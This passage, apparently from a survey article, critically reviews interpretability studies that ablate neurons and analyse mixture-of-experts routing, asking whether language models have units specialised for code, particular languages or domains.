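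Yin and colleagues measured the damage with programming problems instead. They set the neurons selected by PLS to zero in both the attention and feed-forward layers, let the model make three attempts at each problem, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed all the tests. They also removed random sets of the same sizes. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages of problems solved:

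| Neurons removed | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| C++ set (2,290) | 6.7 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Java set (1,008) | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
| Python set (4,656) | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| Go set (315) | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| Random (2,290) | 31.1 | 42.1 | 36.6 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
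| Random (4,656) | 36.6 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 31.1 | 37.2 |
| Random (315) | 42.7 | 53.7 | 48.2 | 32.9 | 42.7 |

Removing the Go neurons had the most language-specific effect. Removing 315 of them nearly eliminated correct solutions in Go but made little difference in Java, Python or JavaScript. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the Go set reduced the share of solved Go problems from 71.3 to 4.3 percent and did less harm to each of the other four languages than removing the same number of random neurons. This is good evidence that the model needs these neurons for Go in particular.

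The Python set is much less specific in the Llama model. Removing it reduced the JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2 percent, while removing the JavaScript set reduced it only to 23.2. By this measure, the "Python neurons" matter more for JavaScript than the "JavaScript neurons" do. Removing the C++ set harmed Java almost as much as removing the Java set did. Yin and colleagues describe the impact on other languages as minimal, which is too strong for Llama, though they also discuss these exceptions and suggest that related languages share neurons. In the Qwen model, removing the Python set hardly affected JavaScript.

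In the random rows, removing 2,290 neurons did more damage than removing 4,656 in every language except Java. Random sets can evidently differ greatly in the damage they cause, so one draw of each size is too few. The C++ set harmed Go and JavaScript no more than the random set of the same size did. Compared with a less damaging random set, the same results would have looked like substantial damage to both languages.

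Removing the PLS sets generally did far more damage to the intended language than removing the sets selected by LAPE. For C++, the number of solved problems fell by 86 percent with PLS and by 4 percent with LAPE. Much of this difference is expected, because PLS ranks neurons by an estimate of how much their removal would matter, while LAPE uses only how often they are active.

Counting solved problems also magnifies small faults. If a removal caused a 5 percent chance of a fatal error at each token, fewer than 1 in 100 programs of 100 tokens would avoid one. The Go neurons might therefore be necessary for only a few constructions that nearly every Go program contains. Measuring the loss at each token of existing Go programs would show whether the damage is widespread or confined to those constructions.

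### Sparing the neurons that every task needs

A set of neurons selected for one text type will often include some that every task depends on. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a simple way to separate these shared neurons from the specific ones. They tested seven models on seven tasks: exam-style questions on Chinese, American and Swiss law, and tasks in mathematics, medicine, everyday physics and translation. For each task, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of the probability of the correct answer, averaged the result over training examples, and listed the top 0.5 percent of neurons.

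Zeroing the neurons on a task's list usually reduced the score on that task to nearly nothing. In three models, the damage was mostly confined to that task. In the two Qwen models, zeroing almost any list lowered scores on almost every task, so there was no sign of specialisation. Onami and colleagues then left the neurons that appeared on all seven lists active and zeroed only the rest of each list.

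| Model | Neurons on each list | On all seven lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |

If the lists were independent, a given neuron's chance of being on all seven would be $0.005^7$, or about $8 \times 10^{-17}$. When the shared neurons were spared, zeroing the rest of a list reduced accuracy mainly on that list's own task in every model. The change is most striking in Qwen3-8B, where sparing 316 of 5,529 neurons kept accuracy on the other tasks from collapsing. A researcher who had studied only American law in this model would have called the entire list legal neurons, including the shared ones.

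The role of the remaining neurons is less clear. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing the full list of neurons for everyday physics reduced accuracy from 83 percent to 0. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get about half of them right. A score of 0 suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Task-specific neurons could therefore be specific to the form of the answer as much as to the subject.

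The baseline scores point to the same problem. Gemma-4-E4B scored less than 1 percent on everyday physics before any neurons were removed. Onami and colleagues write that removing random neurons left performance almost identical, but on Swiss law this removal raised Qwen3-8B's score from 14.2 to 43.6 percent and lowered Gemma-3-12B's from 39.8 to 7.4 percent. Changes this large are hard to explain as gains or losses of legal knowledge. A score based on the probability of the correct answer among the options offered would depend less on whether the model follows the expected format.

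The three legal tasks have something in common beyond their format. Their neuron lists overlapped relatively strongly, and in three models, zeroing the neurons on one list tended to slightly harm performance on the other two legal tasks. The questions are in Chinese, English and German, so the vocabulary of one language can't explain this. But several models' legal lists also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and everyday physics. The filter removes only neurons that appear on all seven lists, so a neuron on every list except translation's would stay on the legal lists.

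### Damage within and across domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger version of the damage table. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Each item was a pair of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as $86 + 15$ and $86 + 16$, and the score for neuron $i$ was

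$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\nabla_i \mathcal{L},$$

where the gradient measures how sensitive the model's choice between the two answers is to that neuron. For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 percent of neurons and replaced their activations on every other task with those from the alternative version of the problem. This makes it a resampled ablation.

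| Neurons from a task in | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | below 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All four | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Performance on each domain's tasks also fell more when that domain's neurons were removed than when other domains' neurons were. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else, so the finer divisions don't simply reflect differences in vocabulary between the tasks.

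Code tasks counted as formal reasoning, along with arithmetic and logic. In most of the code tasks, the model had to give the output of a short Python function. Han and colleagues found that mathematics and code shared substantially more neurons with each other than either did with, for instance, physical reasoning. This is evidence against circuitry that serves only code, at least for working out what a program does. The model seems to use some of the same neurons to compute a sum inside a function as it does to compute one on its own.

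The experiment reveals little about neurons that identify text as code, because both problems in a pair are of the same text type. A context neuron that outputs 3 throughout code has an attribution of $(3 - 3)\,\nabla_i \mathcal{L} = 0$, and replacing its activation with the one from the alternative problem would also change nothing. By design, the comparison cancels whatever the two problems share, including their text type. It can detect neurons that determine which answer is correct, and these may be quite different from the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found.

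### When the ranking method changes the answer

Researchers might also want to compare degrees of specialisation, for instance to claim that a model's units are more specialised for code than for prose. Wu and colleagues tested how stable such comparisons are between natural languages, using 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by activation times gradient, removed the top fraction for each language, and measured the change in loss on 44 held-out sentences per language. They then repeated the analysis, this time ranking neurons by how much the size of their activation differed between languages.

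Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have language-specific structure that can be located. But the damage was unequal between languages, and the second ranking method reversed which language was damaged more. The conclusion about which of two languages has the more specialised neurons therefore depended on the ranking method. The two methods measure different things, since a neuron's activation can differ greatly between languages without the neuron having much influence on the loss. For code and prose, it would be safest to fill in the damage table once for each method and treat only the shared conclusions as established.

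### The "language network" and outlier neurons

Han and colleagues also discuss a 2025 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who looked for a "language network" in language models. They borrowed a method from neuroscience called a localizer, which finds the parts of the brain that respond to language by using a contrast such as sentences against lists of non-words. They selected the units in a model that responded more to language and showed that language tasks depended on them. They got mixed results when they extended the approach to reasoning.

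The damage could come from a few outlier neurons that happen to be in the selected set and have far larger activations than the rest. Pochinkov and Schoots may have seen this while removing toxic language from Llama-2-7B. Their first step removed 0.5 percent of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5 percent of the attention neurons, and raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 7.90 to 7.94. After a second step of the same size, perplexity exceeded 100,000, which is worse than guessing at random from the model's 32,000 tokens. Perplexity did not jump like this when they removed only attention neurons. They suspect they had deleted neurons with large activations that interact with layer normalisation.

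Normalisation would make such a deletion harmful everywhere. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard size. Suppose the vector has 4,096 entries, one of size 300 and the rest of size 1. Its length is about 307, but would be 64 without the large entry. If a researcher removes the neuron that produces that entry, all the other entries become 4.8 times as large after rescaling, and every later layer receives inputs unlike any it was trained on.

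Ordinary random sets are a poor control when only a few neurons are critical. If ten neurons out of 458,752 are critical, a random 1 percent of neurons will miss all ten about 90 percent of the time. Removing a random set will therefore usually seem harmless, while a selected set that includes even one of the ten will seem essential for whatever the researcher selected it for. Perhaps one of the random sets that Yin and colleagues drew contained such a neuron, which would explain why removing it did more damage than removing a set twice its size. Reporting the full range of damage over many random sets would reveal these cases, and matching the sets on their largest activations would make the comparison fairer.

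Two further ablations would test the objection directly, one removing only the outliers and the other removing only the selected units that are not outliers. If the outliers were responsible, the first would reproduce most of the damage and the second would cause little. In that case, the damage should also extend to tasks unrelated to language.

Han and colleagues' results favour real specialisation over outliers, because removing their language neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by less than 0.5 percent. Outliers could hardly have caused such selective damage. However, they chose neurons by their effect on specific answers, not with a localizer, so their result does not show that the units AlKhamissi and colleagues found were free of outliers. It also matters whether the intact model can do the other tasks, because a model that already fails at reasoning can't get much worse when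 it loses a generic neuron.

### Redundancy

A model can use a unit even if removing it has little effect, because another unit may provide the same information. Suppose a model uses two neurons on every line of code, both signaling that the text is code, and later layers need only one of them. Removing either neuron leaves the loss unchanged, while removing both raises it by 0.5. Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore make both seem useless.

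Onami and colleagues saw something like this when they removed neurons in order of importance. Removing up to about 100 made no substantial difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell clearly between 100 and 1,000. Removing a single neuron from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model raised the loss by 0.2 percent, which is also compatible with heavy use. If 40 such neurons each had the same effect and the effects added up, removing all of them would raise the loss by 8 percent.

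Pochinkov and Schoots note that when one part of a model is missing, a "backup" part often does its job. This can happen without retraining because later layers receive a different input and respond differently. They recalculated the scores after every step partly because a neuron that was unimportant in the intact model may become important once others are removed. Recalculating helped only slightly. When they used the original scores throughout, accuracy on code sometimes improved again as they removed more neurons late in the process.

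Redundancy affects claims that neurons are specific to one text type, as well as claims that the model uses them. To show that a set of neurons serves only code, a researcher has to show that removing it has little effect on the model's performance on prose. But the neurons may also work on prose, where other neurons can replace them.

One way to check is to remove the code set from a model that has already lost its prose set. In model A above, removing the code set raised the loss on prose by 0.02, and removing the prose set raised it by 0.35. If the two sets contributed independently, removing both should raise it by about 0.37. A rise of 0.60 would suggest that the code set also helps the model predict prose, and that the prose set compensated when only the code set was removed.

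## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a researcher can compare text types by counting how often the router selects each expert for each type. This is simpler than in an ordinary transformer, where every neuron processes every token and the researcher has to choose a score or a threshold before saying which neurons handle code.

### How the router selects experts

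The router in each layer is a matrix $P$ with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's hidden state $h$ (the rescaled vector from the residual stream) to get one number per expert, converts these numbers into probabilities, and keeps the $k$ experts with the highest. If $T_k$ is the set of selected experts and $F_i(h)$ the output of expert $i$, the layer computes

$$g = P h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T_k} w_i\,F_i(h), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T_k} p_j}.$$

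Mixtral (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*) has 8 experts per layer and selects 2 for each token. OLMoE (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*) has 64 smaller experts per layer and selects 8, using $p_i$ itself as the weight. Some models also have shared experts that process every token. These don't enter the counts because the model uses them equally often for every text type.

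An expert outside $T_k$ contributes exactly zero, so no threshold is needed to decide whether an expert is active. The router's choice of experts also strongly affects the model's predictions. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, overrode the router of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that selects 8 of 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. Selecting 8 experts at random raised perplexity from 6.64 to 117.39 on Wikipedia text and from 2.59 to 18.69 on Python code. Keeping the router's selection but giving all 8 experts equal weight raised perplexity only to 9.95 and 3.11, respectively. The experts are therefore not interchangeable, though they could differ in ways unrelated to text type.

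Routing counts, like activations, can differ between text types just because the types contain different proportions of certain tokens. Jiang and colleagues found that the indentation tokens in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Suppose white space makes up 20 percent of code and almost none of prose, and Mixtral's router sends all of it to one pair of experts and spreads everything else evenly. Each expert in the pair would then process $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 40$ percent of code tokens but about 25 percent of prose tokens, even though the router responds only to white space.

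Training usually includes load balancing, a penalty or adjustment that keeps the experts about equally busy. An expert that handles more than its share of code must therefore handle less than its share of something else.

### Chance levels

If the router used all experts equally, each expert would process $k/E$ of the tokens, where $E$ is the number of experts. This is 25 percent in Mixtral and 12.5 percent in OLMoE. Each expert's share of all *selections* would be lower, at $1/E$, because each token counts $k$ times. In Mixtral this share is 12.5 percent, the same as OLMoE's share of tokens, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

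Researchers also compare lists of the most-used experts. Two unrelated lists of $N$ experts, each chosen from $E$, share $N/E$ of their members on average. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on either, which gives lower values. For example, two unrelated lists of 8 experts out of 64 share one expert on average and contain 15 between them, so the Jaccard overlap expected by chance is about $1/15$, or 0.07. A value of 0.5 corresponds to slightly more than 5 shared experts out of 8, which is stronger agreement than most readers would assume.

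An overlap near 1 is evidence against specialisation, because a router that treated two text types alike would produce identical lists apart from sampling noise. An overlap near the chance level is evidence of specialisation.

### Mixtral and OLMoE

Jiang and colleagues counted how often Mixtral's router selected each expert on subsets of the Pile, in the first, middle and last layers. The distributions were very similar for ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, although the researchers had expected some experts to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or biology. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics exercises produced a slightly different distribution. They concluded that the router responds more to syntax than to topic.

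They also counted how often consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert, which would happen 12.5 percent of the time by chance. On GitHub code it happened for 14.9 percent of tokens in the first layer, 28.1 percent in the middle layer and 19.7 percent in the last. Consecutive tokens in the later layers therefore share a first-choice expert more often than chance would predict, so neighbouring selections are not independent observations.

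Muennighoff and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about OLMoE in the same year, reporting that its experts specialise by both domain and vocabulary. The vocabulary specialisation may partly explain the domain specialisation, because different domains use different mixes of tokens.

Mixtral and OLMoE differ in the number of experts and possibly in how those experts were initialised. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that Mixtral's developers copied the feed-forward blocks of an existing model to make its experts, a method known as sparse upcycling. The experts would then have started out identical, which could explain why they specialised so little. OLMoE's developers trained its experts from scratch. With only these two models, we can't tell whether the size or the origin of the experts caused the difference in specialisation.

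### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that specialisation is much less common than researchers believe. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains such as mathematics, physics, and business and law. They recorded the routing probabilities at the last token of each question's prompt, averaged them by domain, and compared the domains' top $k$ experts in each layer.

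The table adds two reference values to their results, the chance Jaccard and one for the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if all experts get equal weight and approaches 1 if a few get all the weight.

| Model | Experts selected | Mean Jaccard | Lowest Jaccard | Chance Jaccard | Gini | $1 - k/E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
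| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

A Jaccard of 0.87 means that two domains share about 7.4 of their top 8 experts, far more than expected by chance. The Gini coefficients add little. If every prompt went to the same $k$ of $E$ experts with equal weights, and the others counted as zero, the Gini coefficient would be $1 - k/E$. This value rises from 0.875 to 0.938 simply because the router selects 8 experts from 128 instead of 64, yet Wang, Xu and colleagues take the higher coefficient in Qwen3 as a sign that larger pools of experts increase the dominance of a few.

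They call the most consistently used experts a "standing committee". To qualify, an expert must be in the top $k$ for at least eight of the nine domains, and no other candidate may have both a better average rank and a steadier one. The committees had one to five members per layer and received up to 70.5 percent of the routing weight. Membership depended heavily on $k$, the number of experts the router selects. When the researchers reduced OLMoE's $k$ from 8 to 6, only 39 percent of the original members remained.

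To test whether the committees matter, the researchers suppressed one layer's committee at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the layers they highlight, this lowered the share of correct answers from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent and raised the share of prompts with no answer from 3 percent to at least 36 percent. The committee in one of these layers was a single expert. When the model did answer, it was right less often than the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it had probably lost more than knowledge of the subjects. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing random experts or others selected equally often, so it is unclear whether committee members matter more than other frequently selected experts.

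### WikiText and code

Chen and Yao recorded every selection in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B over 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text (a collection called WikiText) and 500,000 tokens of code. If $C$ and $W$ are the shares of selections that each expert receives on code and on WikiText, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12 \sum_i C_i \ln\frac{C_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i W_i \ln\frac{W_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{C_i + W_i}{2}.$$

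The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ if they have no expert in common. It averaged 0.258 over the layers. A layer would have about this divergence if half of its experts received 84 percent of the selections on code and 16 percent on WikiText.

To estimate sampling noise, they repeatedly drew selections from the distribution for a single text type, which gave a divergence of only 0.000032. This estimate treats each selection as independent, and the runs of repeated experts in Mixtral's routing suggest that they are not. But even if the true noise were a hundred times higher, it would be about one eightieth of the measured difference, so noise can't explain the result, although a composition effect still could.

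The 64 most-used experts for code and the 64 most-used for WikiText had about 10 experts in common, an overlap of 0.164, compared with 0.250 by chance. Overlap here is the fraction of each list that is shared, not the Jaccard index, which would be 0.14 by chance. A comparison between layers with different types of attention confirms this. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so lists from different layers should overlap only by chance, and these overlapped by 0.251.

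Chen and Yao interpret the low overlap as the router actively keeping each text type away from the other's experts, but load balancing could produce the same result. If all experts must process about the same number of tokens overall, those that process the most prose must process less of the other training data, which probably included a lot of code.

They also calculated how much of the routing weight on code would remain if one kept only half of the experts in each layer. The half most used on code accounted for 81.3 percent and the half most used on WikiText for 38.0 percent, while a random half would account for about 50 percent. These figures describe how often the router selects the experts, not how much worse the model would become without the others.

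### Why the studies disagree

The nine MMLU domains are subjects within one exam, all in English and multiple-choice format, so they are not text types in the sense that prose and code are. A router could route exam questions very differently from program code and still route chemistry and law questions alike.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, provide some evidence on how much a text's format affects which neurons contribute most. They ranked the neurons inside experts by their contribution over all tokens of a text, then compared the lists of top neurons for different kinds of text. When the broad subject or language was the same but one text was multiple-choice and the other free generation, the lists shared 35 percent of their neurons on average. Lists from two samples with the same subject and format shared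 67 percent for multiple-choice text and 61 percent for free generation.

However, format alone probably doesn't explain a Jaccard similarity of 0.87. When Zhou and colleagues used only multiple-choice text (general chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese), the lists for different domains still shared only 25 percent of their neurons in OLMoE and 18 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models belong to families that the committee study examined. The comparison is imperfect because Zhou and colleagues studied neurons rather than experts, and because Chinese differs from the other domains in language.

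The position of the recorded token may matter more. MMLU prompts commonly end with "Answer:", after which the model should produce one of four letters. If the prompts in the committee study ended this way, every recorded expert selection came from the same token, with the same few likely continuations. Routing could hardly differ between subjects at that token, even if it differed at every other one. Repeating the analysis over all tokens, or over the subject-specific words in each question, would show whether routing differs elsewhere in the prompt.

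In a case study, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that the router repeatedly sent words such as "which", "the" and "in" to the same committee members in several domains. They conclude that the committee anchors reasoning and syntax. The simpler explanation is that the router responds to those words wherever they occur.

They also repeated the analysis on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, which would not all end in the same token. Committees of one to four experts appeared there too, so some experts do serve very different inputs, but they were mostly different experts from those in the exam committees. In the 14 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite for which the paper lists both committees, the web and exam committees shared one member in eight layers and none in six, so only 8 of the 28 web committee members also belonged to the exam committee of the same layer. Chance would give about one, so there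 is some continuity, but much less than "domain-invariant" suggests.

Expert size can't explain this disagreement, because the three models in the committee study and Qwen3.6 all have many small experts. It could still help explain Mixtral's results. Mixtral has only 8 experts per layer, so each has to cover a much wider range of text than an expert in a layer of 256.

The two results are also partly compatible, because a model can have a few experts that it uses on nearly everything and many others whose use depends on the text type. About 10 experts in a typical layer of Qwen3.6 were among the top 64 for both WikiText and code, and a committee of two or three could be among them.

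### Routing and the geometry of hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that the division of text among experts originates outside the router. The router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar routing scores. To make this precise, let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the few directions in which hidden states vary most. The difference between two hidden states splits into a part along these directions and a remainder. Applying $P$ to both parts and using the triangle inequality gives

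$$\|P h_i - P h_j\| \;\le\; \|P\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| + \|P(I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|,$$

where $\|P\Pi\|$ is the most by which the router can stretch a vector lying along the main directions. If those directions contain nearly all of the variation, the last term is small, and similar hidden states guarantee similar scores.

Two tokens can have similar router scores without having similar hidden states, because the router may ignore the directions in which the hidden states differ. The researchers tested this in five models on 16 web texts. Pairs of tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while dissimilar pairs had either similar or different scores. The researchers write in their abstract that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but these results contradict the claim that they are necessary.

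Similar router scores can still select different experts, because a small change can swap two experts that are nearly tied for the last selected spot. Near ties are probably common when there are many experts. In Qwen3.6, the top 8 experts receive only 18 percent of the router's probability on WikiText, and the next 8 receive another 8 percent.

Routing can differ between text types without a separate mechanism for sorting text. Code and prose differ in their tokens and context, so their hidden states differ, and therefore so do the router's scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical texts and found that pairs from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection. The more similar two texts' hidden states were, the more similar their expert use.

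Routing depends on context as well as on the token itself. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, the first layer sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in an everyday and a programming context, but later layers sent it to increasingly different ones. A six-token sentence showed a similar pattern between everyday and medical contexts. Matched comparisons are meant to detect this kind of within-token effect, but the evidence here is one word and one sentence. The developers of OpenMoE, an earlier model, had found that routing did not depend on context, a result that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to insufficient training.

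Load balancing determines which differences between hidden states can affect routing. Write each hidden state in a training batch as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the part they all share. The researchers show, in a simplified model, that balancing the load pushes $P\mu$, the contribution of $\mu$ to the router's scores, towards the same value for every expert. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which experts are selected, so routing comes to depend on $\xi_i$ rather than $\mu$.

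Whether the router can respond to text type therefore depends on what the batch contains. If a batch contains only code, the information that identifies the text as code is part of $\mu$, and the router learns to ignore it. If the batch mixes code and prose, that information is in $\xi_i$ and can still affect routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this may be why Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that balancing over small batches removed specialisation by topic.

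The geometry argument doesn't entirely rule out code experts. An expert can still receive most of its tokens from code, and training will then adapt its weights mainly to code. But we can't infer that the router sorts text by a category such as "code", because it may sort by any property of the hidden states that happens to be more common in code. The same limit applies to neurons, since a neuron's input also depends on the hidden state's projection onto a fixed direction.

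Several of their experiments show how poorly human categories can predict routing. In one, they ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the experts that together handled 80 percent of the selections. The lists for solutions to the same problem by different models had a Jaccard overlap of about 60 percent, no more than the lists for solutions to different problems by the same model.

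The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret without a chance level. If each list contained half of a layer's experts, unrelated lists would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. If the router used all experts equally, each list would contain 80 percent of them, and the chance value would be 0.67. The comparison between the two conditions is easier to interpret, and suggests that which model wrote a solution affects routing about as much as the problem does. Routing may therefore follow style as well as subject.

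Routing in gpt-oss-20b also changed between the prompt and the answer. In the later layers, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used the same experts while the model processed them, but their routing diverged once the model began to answer the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10 percent on prompts but by much more on answers. Routing on different prompts was less similar without the chat-formatting markers. A researcher who recorded only formatted prompts could easily miss that these layers distinguish text types.

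### Experts with several specialities

Even if experts don't correspond to domains, they might correspond to something narrower. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose in *RouterInterp* that each expert specialises in a collection of unrelated details. The same reasoning applies to a neuron that responds to both Python and romance novels.

They tested this with sparse-autoencoder features. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, had a language model describe each feature, and grouped the descriptions of all features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. If an expert had a single domain, all its features should fall into one cluster, while random assignment to 50 clusters of equal size would spread them over about 16.6.

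These results are good evidence that the experts are not single-topic specialists, but they don't rule out broad specialists. A code expert might have features for loops, imports, error messages and indentation, which could easily fall into four clusters. The random value is also somewhat too high if the clusters differ in size, because features would then land in the same large clusters more often. A more direct test for text types would be to count how many of an expert's 20 features are mainly active on code.

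Lasy and colleagues also report that each expert receives text from the Pile's subsets in roughly the same proportions as they appear in the whole corpus. This seems to conflict with the strong specialisation reported for OLMoE, but the counting method may explain part of the conflict. GitHub makes up about 8 percent of the Pile. An expert that the router selected twice as often on code as on other text would still get only about 15 percent of its tokens from code, so its mix of text would look fairly ordinary.

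### Neurons inside experts

Zhou and colleagues looked for specialisation at the level of neurons within experts. They scored neuron $n$ in expert $e$ by the total size of its contributions to the layer's output on a set of texts $D$,

$$I_n(D) = \|w_n\| \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big[p_e(t)\,a_n(t)\big]^2},$$

where $a_n(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $w_n$ its output vector and $p_e(t)$ the routing weight of its expert, which is zero when the router does not select the expert. They used nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each appeared in both generation and multiple-choice format, while code appeared only as generation. Each group had 128 documents, which they split into two samples.

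The next table gives results for the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer, so random lists would share 6.25 percent of their neurons. An expert counts as enriched for a domain if it contains more of the neurons selected for that domain alone than expected from its size and mix. The last column is the share of selections that enriched experts receive on their own domain minus their share on other domains.

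| Model | Neurons shared, same domain | Neurons shared, different domains | Experts enriched for a domain | Their share of its exclusive neurons | Extra routing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% | 16.2% | 83.1% | 26.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2% | 19.5% | 13.6% | 83.0% | 19.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 19.3% | 13.4% | 83.4% | 20.7 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 18.1% | 83.3% | 19.6 points |
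| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 57.8% | 15.2% | 23.3% | 66.4% | 3.7 points |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 74.3% | 23.7% | 17.5% | 72.4% | 13.5 points |

The gap between the first two columns could come entirely from routing, because a neuron scores zero whenever its expert is idle. Zhou and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they kept the number of selected neurons in each expert the same but chose the neurons at random. Two samples from the same domain in Qwen3 would then share 37.7 percent of their neurons, compared with the 66.1 percent observed, so the overlap comes from particular neurons as well as from shared experts.

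Second, they considered what would happen if domains differed only in routing. Neurons inside an expert would rank in the same order of importance for every domain, so two domains that used the same expert would select mostly the same neurons from it. The lists for different domains would then share 22 to 54 percent of their neurons, depending on the model and the length of the lists. The actual overlap was lower in every case, at 20 to 75 percent of the expected value. Different domains therefore rely on different neurons even within the experts they share.

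An expert can be active on many text types, as the committee study found, while different neurons inside it contribute on each, which helps reconcile the studies of routing. The router also tends to select an expert more often for a domain when the expert has many neurons for that domain. The correlation ranges from 0.37 to 0.67 across models, but falls to 0.16–0.38 when the researchers correct each neuron's score for how often the router selects its expert.

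Part of the difference between domains must also come from vocabulary, since code and medical questions contain different words. Zhou and colleagues report that the gap between same-domain and different-domain lists largely remained when they compared only tokens that occur in all domains. Different vocabulary alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, though the tokens surrounding the shared ones still differ between domains.

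Removing the top neurons for a domain showed that the model relied on them, but not that they were exclusive to that domain.

Their pruning experiments show more clearly how much the choice of neurons matters. They deleted half of the neurons in the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those with the highest total importance across eleven domains. The model then scored 4.0 percent on MBPP and 0.6 percent on HumanEval, two sets of programming problems. When they kept the same number of neurons but calculated importance from only the five domains that involve generating text, it scored 66.8 percent on MBPP and 63.4 percent on HumanEval.

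The ability to write programs therefore depends heavily on which neurons remain inside the experts. The experiment does not show that these neurons are specific to code, because the five domains also included other kinds of generation, and the model's performance on generation tasks in general rose from 36 to 62 percent of its original level. Some of the recovered neurons may be needed to produce any long answer. Repeating the deletion with only code left out of the calculation would show how many are specific to programming.

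## How a unit comes to respond to a text type

Recording a unit's activations can show that it responds to code, and removing the unit can show that the model uses it. Neither method shows how the unit gets the information that the text is code. To claim that the model has circuitry specialised for code, researchers also need to know this, because the parts of the model that supply the information may serve every text type.

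How a unit comes to respond to a text type is partly known for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) uses the model's weights to work out how first-layer attention heads give neurons a summary of the surrounding text.

### Attention split into position and content

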